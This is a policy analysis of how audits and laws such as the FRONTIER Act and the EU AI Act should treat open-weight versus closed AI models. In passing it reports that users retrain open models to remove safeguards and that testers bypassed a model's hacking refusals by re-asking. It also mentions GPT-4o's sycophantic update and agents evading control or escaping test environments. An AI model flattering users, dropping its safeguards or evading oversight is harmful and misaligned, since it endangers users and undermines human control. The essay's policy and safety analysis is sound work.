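An IVO that finds a serious flaw in a closed model can ask the developer to repair it that week. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can repair or recall the copies other people have downloaded. A law that ignores this difference could let dangerous open-weight models through, and one written for closed services could require open developers to do things that are impossible after the weights are public.

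### From a closed service to a public download

*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) describes openness as a spectrum that includes training data, code and documentation as well as weights. The table shows some of a developer's main options.

| Release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal use only** | Nothing | Change or delete the model |
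| **Hosted service** | Answers to their requests | Filter requests, ban users, repair or withdraw the model |
| **Structured access** | Deeper access for chosen researchers | Decide who gets in and on what terms |
| **Public weights, restrictive licence** | A copy to run and alter | Sue companies that break the licence |
| **Public weights, permissive licence** | The same, with few conditions | Publish a better version and hope people use it |
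| **Weights, training data and code** | Enough to study how the developer made the model | Publish a better version and hope people use it |

A developer can make a hosted model available for public download, but it cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

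Casper and colleagues therefore recommend research on staged release, in which a developer offers partial access and publishes the weights only after seeing how people use the model.

### What publishing the weights changes

Many common safeguards, such as checking who customers are and filtering their requests, work only on a service the developer controls. A standard that required these measures of every developer would in effect ban open-weight models, including harmless ones. California legislators faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their models. They limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, and the governor later vetoed the bill for other reasons.

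Evaluators have to test what a skilled user could turn an open-weight model into. Users can retrain a copy to remove its refusals or teach it new skills, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. The model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

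Open weights make some checks easier for customers as well as researchers. A customer can confirm that it has the audited model by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, which users of a closed service can't do, as the dispute over Google's "Deep Think" mode showed. But an auditor still has to go inside the company to find out what the developer trained the model on, whether managers ignored a warning, and what the company's unreleased models can do, because the weights don't show these things.

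An auditor should also say exactly how the model was running. In August, Agarwal (2026) of Anzen Research, a little-known group, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. One version ran on Moonshot's own service with reasoning and a filter switched on, and the other ran on another company's computers with neither. The results differed so much that Agarwal considered any single summary score too unstable for policy. The host, the reasoning and the filter all differed between the two versions, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. Even so, an audit of the weights alone would not cover every service that uses them, so large hosting companies may need audits of their own.

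Incident reporting has a similar gap, because the developer of an open model may never learn what happened on someone else's computer. If it does learn of an incident and publishes a corrected version, users don't have to install it.

Open release also makes it harder to reward developers for being careful. After an accident, the developer and the company that altered the model may each blame the other, and an insurer will struggle to price the developer's risk without knowing who uses the model. Government buyers benefit, however, because they can run an audited copy privately, and the developer can't later change it or take it away.

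### The same limit with different proof

A fair rule would set the same risk limit for every release and let each developer choose how to prove it meets that limit. Suppose the limit is $20 million of expected harm a year, and two companies have identical models that would each cause $1 billion of expected harm a year without safeguards. The first company runs a closed service, and an audit finds that its filters and monitoring prevent 99% of the harm. The remaining $10 million is within the limit, so the model passes.

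The second company plans to publish its weights. Its filters are equally good, but people who want to do harm will remove them, so the assessor should count most of the $1 billion. To pass, the company could train a model that knows too little to cause that much harm, or show that restoring the missing knowledge would be too expensive for attackers.

The second company also has to look further ahead. Suppose it trains a weaker model that would cause $5 million of harm in the first year, and that better hacking tools double the figure every year. The harm reaches $40 million in the fourth year, twice the limit, and the company can do nothing about it, whereas a closed developer could have withdrawn the model. Defences might instead improve and reduce the harm, but the assessor has to forecast which will happen before the release, and should leave a bigger margin for error.

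Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They keep the limits from a companion framework for frontier AI in general, but want evaluations of an open-weight model to trigger action at a lower level of dangerous capability. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Z.AI is therefore endorsing stricter treatment of its own products. But according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, its GLM-5.2 model was far behind the best closed models on safety, though only a few months behind them in ability.

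Tse and colleagues seem too quick to leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse. Their reason is that they find no substantial evidence for this, but a developer that discovers its model evading human control can shut down only its own service, not the copies that other people run.

Bateman and colleagues want developers to consider marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do. This is reasonable, since a release does little extra damage if its abilities are already freely available. But the baseline rises with every release. If five releases each add 20% to the harm, none looks alarming on its own, yet together they multiply the harm by about 2.5 (1.2⁵), so regulators would also need an overall limit.

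### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to make a new model safer to publish by teaching it less about hacking. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding.

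Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only a sixth of the improvement over the older Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

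Removing dangerous material from the training data suits an open release because an attacker can't simply delete this safeguard, as they could an output filter, and has to supply the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with dangerous biology. Models that had never seen the material resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of words), which made them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

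Filtering may work less well for hacking, because attack and defence require overlapping skills, such as finding flaws in software. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question and cite an ineffective attempt to filter data for gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes technical safeguards for open-weight models in general as immature.

Outside tests of K3.1 Pro are not very reassuring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three simulated computer networks, where the model did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. In July the institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that lag to find and repair weaknesses before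 the same abilities become available without safeguards.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a lenient baseline, because the frontier consists of closed models whose developers can watch for misuse and ban users. An open-weight model a few months behind them could still do more harm. Other downloadable models are a better comparison. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks on its test, so K3.1 Pro may have added little on tasks of that kind. Results on the simulated networks suggest that it added more.

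In a suitable audit, auditors would confirm from Moonshot's training records that the company removed the material. They would then give specialists a fixed budget, perhaps $1 million, to try to restore the model's hacking skills, and would report how far the specialists got. Moonshot opened its hosted service on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. That twelve-day gap is shorter than the European code's 20 business days for most tests.

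### How the FRONTIER Act treats published weights

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, applies the same test of benefits and risks to open and closed models. It gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", but only when the change is significant enough to need a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Department of Commerce would write the criteria, and could decide that publishing a frontier model's weights for the first time always counts as a substantial modification.

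The timing of reports is a bigger problem. A developer would have to publish its report on a new or substantially modified model by the time it makes the model available. If readers find something alarming in a closed developer's report, the company can still withdraw the model. An open developer could publish the report and the weights at the same time, and it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. The bill doesn't require even the largest companies to wait for an IVO's assessment before publishing weights. The government could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but thousands of people might already have copies by then. Congress could correct this by requiring the assessment before developers publish weights.

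Emergency orders would also be weaker against an open-weight model. An order would cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted with them, so anyone else with a copy could keep using the model.

The bill is unclear about companies that adapt someone else's model. It adds the computing power used in a model's original training to the power used in any later retraining. On one reading, a startup that spends $10,000 adjusting a downloaded frontier model has trained a frontier model of its own, and must publish a report and disclose incidents. On another, only the original developer counts, so someone who removes every safeguard has no duties. The department could ask whether the change made the model more dangerous.

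The bill covers companies operating in foreign commerce, which may include Moonshot, but American officials would find it hard to collect a fine in Beijing. If American developers were the only ones who obeyed the rules, people who wanted open weights could download Chinese models. A strict rule might then do more to reduce the number of American open-weight models than to reduce the risk.

### Europe's exemption and its limits

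The EU's AI Act is more lenient towards most open models than closed ones. A developer qualifies for the lighter rules if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. It then doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that other developers keep for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. Qualifying developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

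These exemptions end when a model poses systemic risk. Frontier developers therefore face nearly the same duties whether they publish their weights or not. One difference is that the code of practice requires a signatory to protect weights from theft only until it publishes them. The code also exempts a model from the security requirements if people can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little.

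A model doesn't qualify for the exemption just because its weights are public. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that charge for use or restrict it, for example by the number of users. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 puts commercial obligations on companies that sell access to the model, so K3 would probably fail this condition.

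The European rules are weakest on people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, someone who retrains a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards can take far less. Training takes about six operations per token for every parameter the model uses, so retraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. A third of the computing power used to train a model at the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations is more than 18,000 times that amount.

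### What an audit costs a smaller developer

A thorough audit costs a small developer nearly as much as it costs a large one. Suppose it costs $5 million a year, including staff time. The table shows how large that cost would be relative to the size of a company that has just reached each legal threshold.

| Threshold | Audit cost as a share of revenue | Audit cost as a share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|
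| **Illinois: $500 million revenue a year** | 1% | No spending threshold |
| **FRONTIER Act, middle tier: $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending over three years** | 30% | 1.5% |
| **FRONTIER Act, top tier: $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending over three years** | 0.3% | 0.15% |

A company whose audits would cost 30% of its revenue is funded by investors rather than sales, so that percentage makes the burden look heavier than it is. If the company can raise $1 billion to develop AI, an extra $15 million for three audits probably won't decide whether it enters the market. Comparing audit costs with revenue may be especially misleading for companies that give their weights away, because they sell less.

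Waiting for an audit could cost a company more than the audit itself. A company that spends $1 billion over three years spends about $900,000 a day. If an audit delayed a release by 30 days, the company would spend another $27 million before it could start earning from the model. The actual loss would be smaller because staff could work on something else in the meantime, but a small company with one product has less other work for them. Deadlines for auditors may help newcomers more than lower fees would.

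Large companies can use standards to burden smaller rivals, and they could do the same to open developers. For example, closed developers, who already monitor all use of their models, could promote a rule requiring every company to do so, which an open developer can't. The people writing a standard should therefore include open developers, and should state which risk each requirement reduces so that a company can propose another way to reduce it.

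### Cooperating without a cartel

American competition law generally forbids rivals to fix prices or restrict output together. Courts judge many other agreements by their overall effect, under the "rule of reason". Brookings cites a Supreme Court warning that companies may avoid even useful cooperation if they can't tell in advance whether it is legal. It wants the competition authorities to issue a statement on AI safety like their 2014 one on cyberthreats, in which they reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. Microsoft and IBM, which might benefit from such a statement, donate to Brookings.

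By that reasoning, OpenAI could probably tell Anthropic how an agent escaped from a test environment, and the two could develop a shared test. An agreement to delay their next models by six months would be much riskier legally, because it would limit what customers could buy. Even a sincere concern for safety might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule against competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that want to slow down together would face much less legal risk if a law required it.

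The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act already lets companies exchange information about cyberthreats without antitrust liability. The June draft of the federal AI bill would have extended the act through fiscal year 2035, a provision that two technology trade groups praised, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has no such provision.

An auditor that works inside rival companies, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI, could also carry secrets between them, perhaps by accident. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could remove trade secrets from a published report, but would have to describe and justify what it removed. The Department of Commerce would get the full text. If federal or state officials thought a company had cut too much from an IVO's report, the department could review the cuts within 30 days. The public could not obtain the full report through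 a freedom-of-information request.

This is a reasonable balance, and open developers need it too. Moonshot can publish weights without revealing its training data or methods, but an auditor would have to see both to check what Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### One national rule or several state rules?

Companies often complain that they will have to prove the same thing to several states. Only Illinois so far requires an outside audit, but other states may copy it. Suppose $4 million of the $5 million audit pays for examining the company, and $1 million for a report in the form a particular state wants. If five states each required a separate full audit, the company would pay $25 million a year. If they accepted a single examination but each required its own report, it would pay $9 million a year.

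States could agree to this themselves. California's SB 53 already allows the state to accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rule is at least as strict.

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter, would go further. The federal government has much better access to intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers than the states do, and a single rule is easiest for a company with few lawyers to follow. A developer also can't easily offer one model in Illinois and another in Indiana, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for people who can't vote there.

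Opponents of preemption fear losing state protections. Roll Call reported in June that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that states had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected that a national standard should provide at least as much protection as the state laws it displaces.

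The June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. The July bill is narrower, covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but it has no expiry date. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI could presumably continue. State attorneys general could also ask to receive federal reports and help enforce the federal duties, which partly addresses the worry that the federal government might not enforce them.

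The July bill does well by Steinhauser's test for the very largest developers, because no state requires an adequacy assessment. It does badly for some others, because it would stop states from imposing new duties in these areas on any AI developer, including those its own rules don't cover. The laboratory that had spent $12 billion and earned only $40 million would not face the federal audit, and no state could newly require one.

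The bill could also leave a gap in time between state and federal requirements. It sets no later starting date for preemption, but gives large developers a year before they must publish a safety framework. If it became law on 1 July 2027, California might be unable to enforce its own requirement for a year before the federal one began. A court might read the ban on "new" obligations as sparing existing state laws. However, Trahan's office wrote that the June draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's promised update could settle the matter by displacing each state duty only when a matching federal duty takes effect, and only for companies that the federal duty covers.

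### Could an audit help a newcomer?

A hospital choosing between OpenAI and an unknown startup can't easily tell whether the startup is careful, so it may choose the better-known company. If a trusted auditor finds both models equally safe, the startup can compete on price and quality. Suppose the startup is bidding for contracts that would earn it $50 million in profit. A $5 million audit pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning them by more than ten percentage points.

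There is some evidence from online shopping that certification can help less established sellers. Daniel Elfenbein, Raymond Fisman and Brian McManus (2015) compared nearly identical listings on eBay's British site and found that a "top rated seller" badge increased demand. The badge helped most when the seller had a short record and few competitors had one. But eBay gave the badge away free and based it on many completed sales. An AI startup would have to pay for an audit, and its customers would see few disasters that could show whether the auditors were right.

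Evidence from European privacy law is less encouraging. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising firms, fell by 15% for EU visitors within a week of the General Data Protection Regulation taking effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. But the privacy rules applied to companies of almost every size, while frontier AI laws put their heaviest duties on companies with large revenues or budgets.

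Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, so nobody can measure yet how mandatory audits affect competition among frontier developers. Legislators could reduce the risk to newcomers by pooling audit fees and charging each company in proportion to its revenue. If three developers with yearly revenues of $20 billion, $10 billion and $50 million shared the cost of three $5 million audits this way, the smallest would pay about $25,000.
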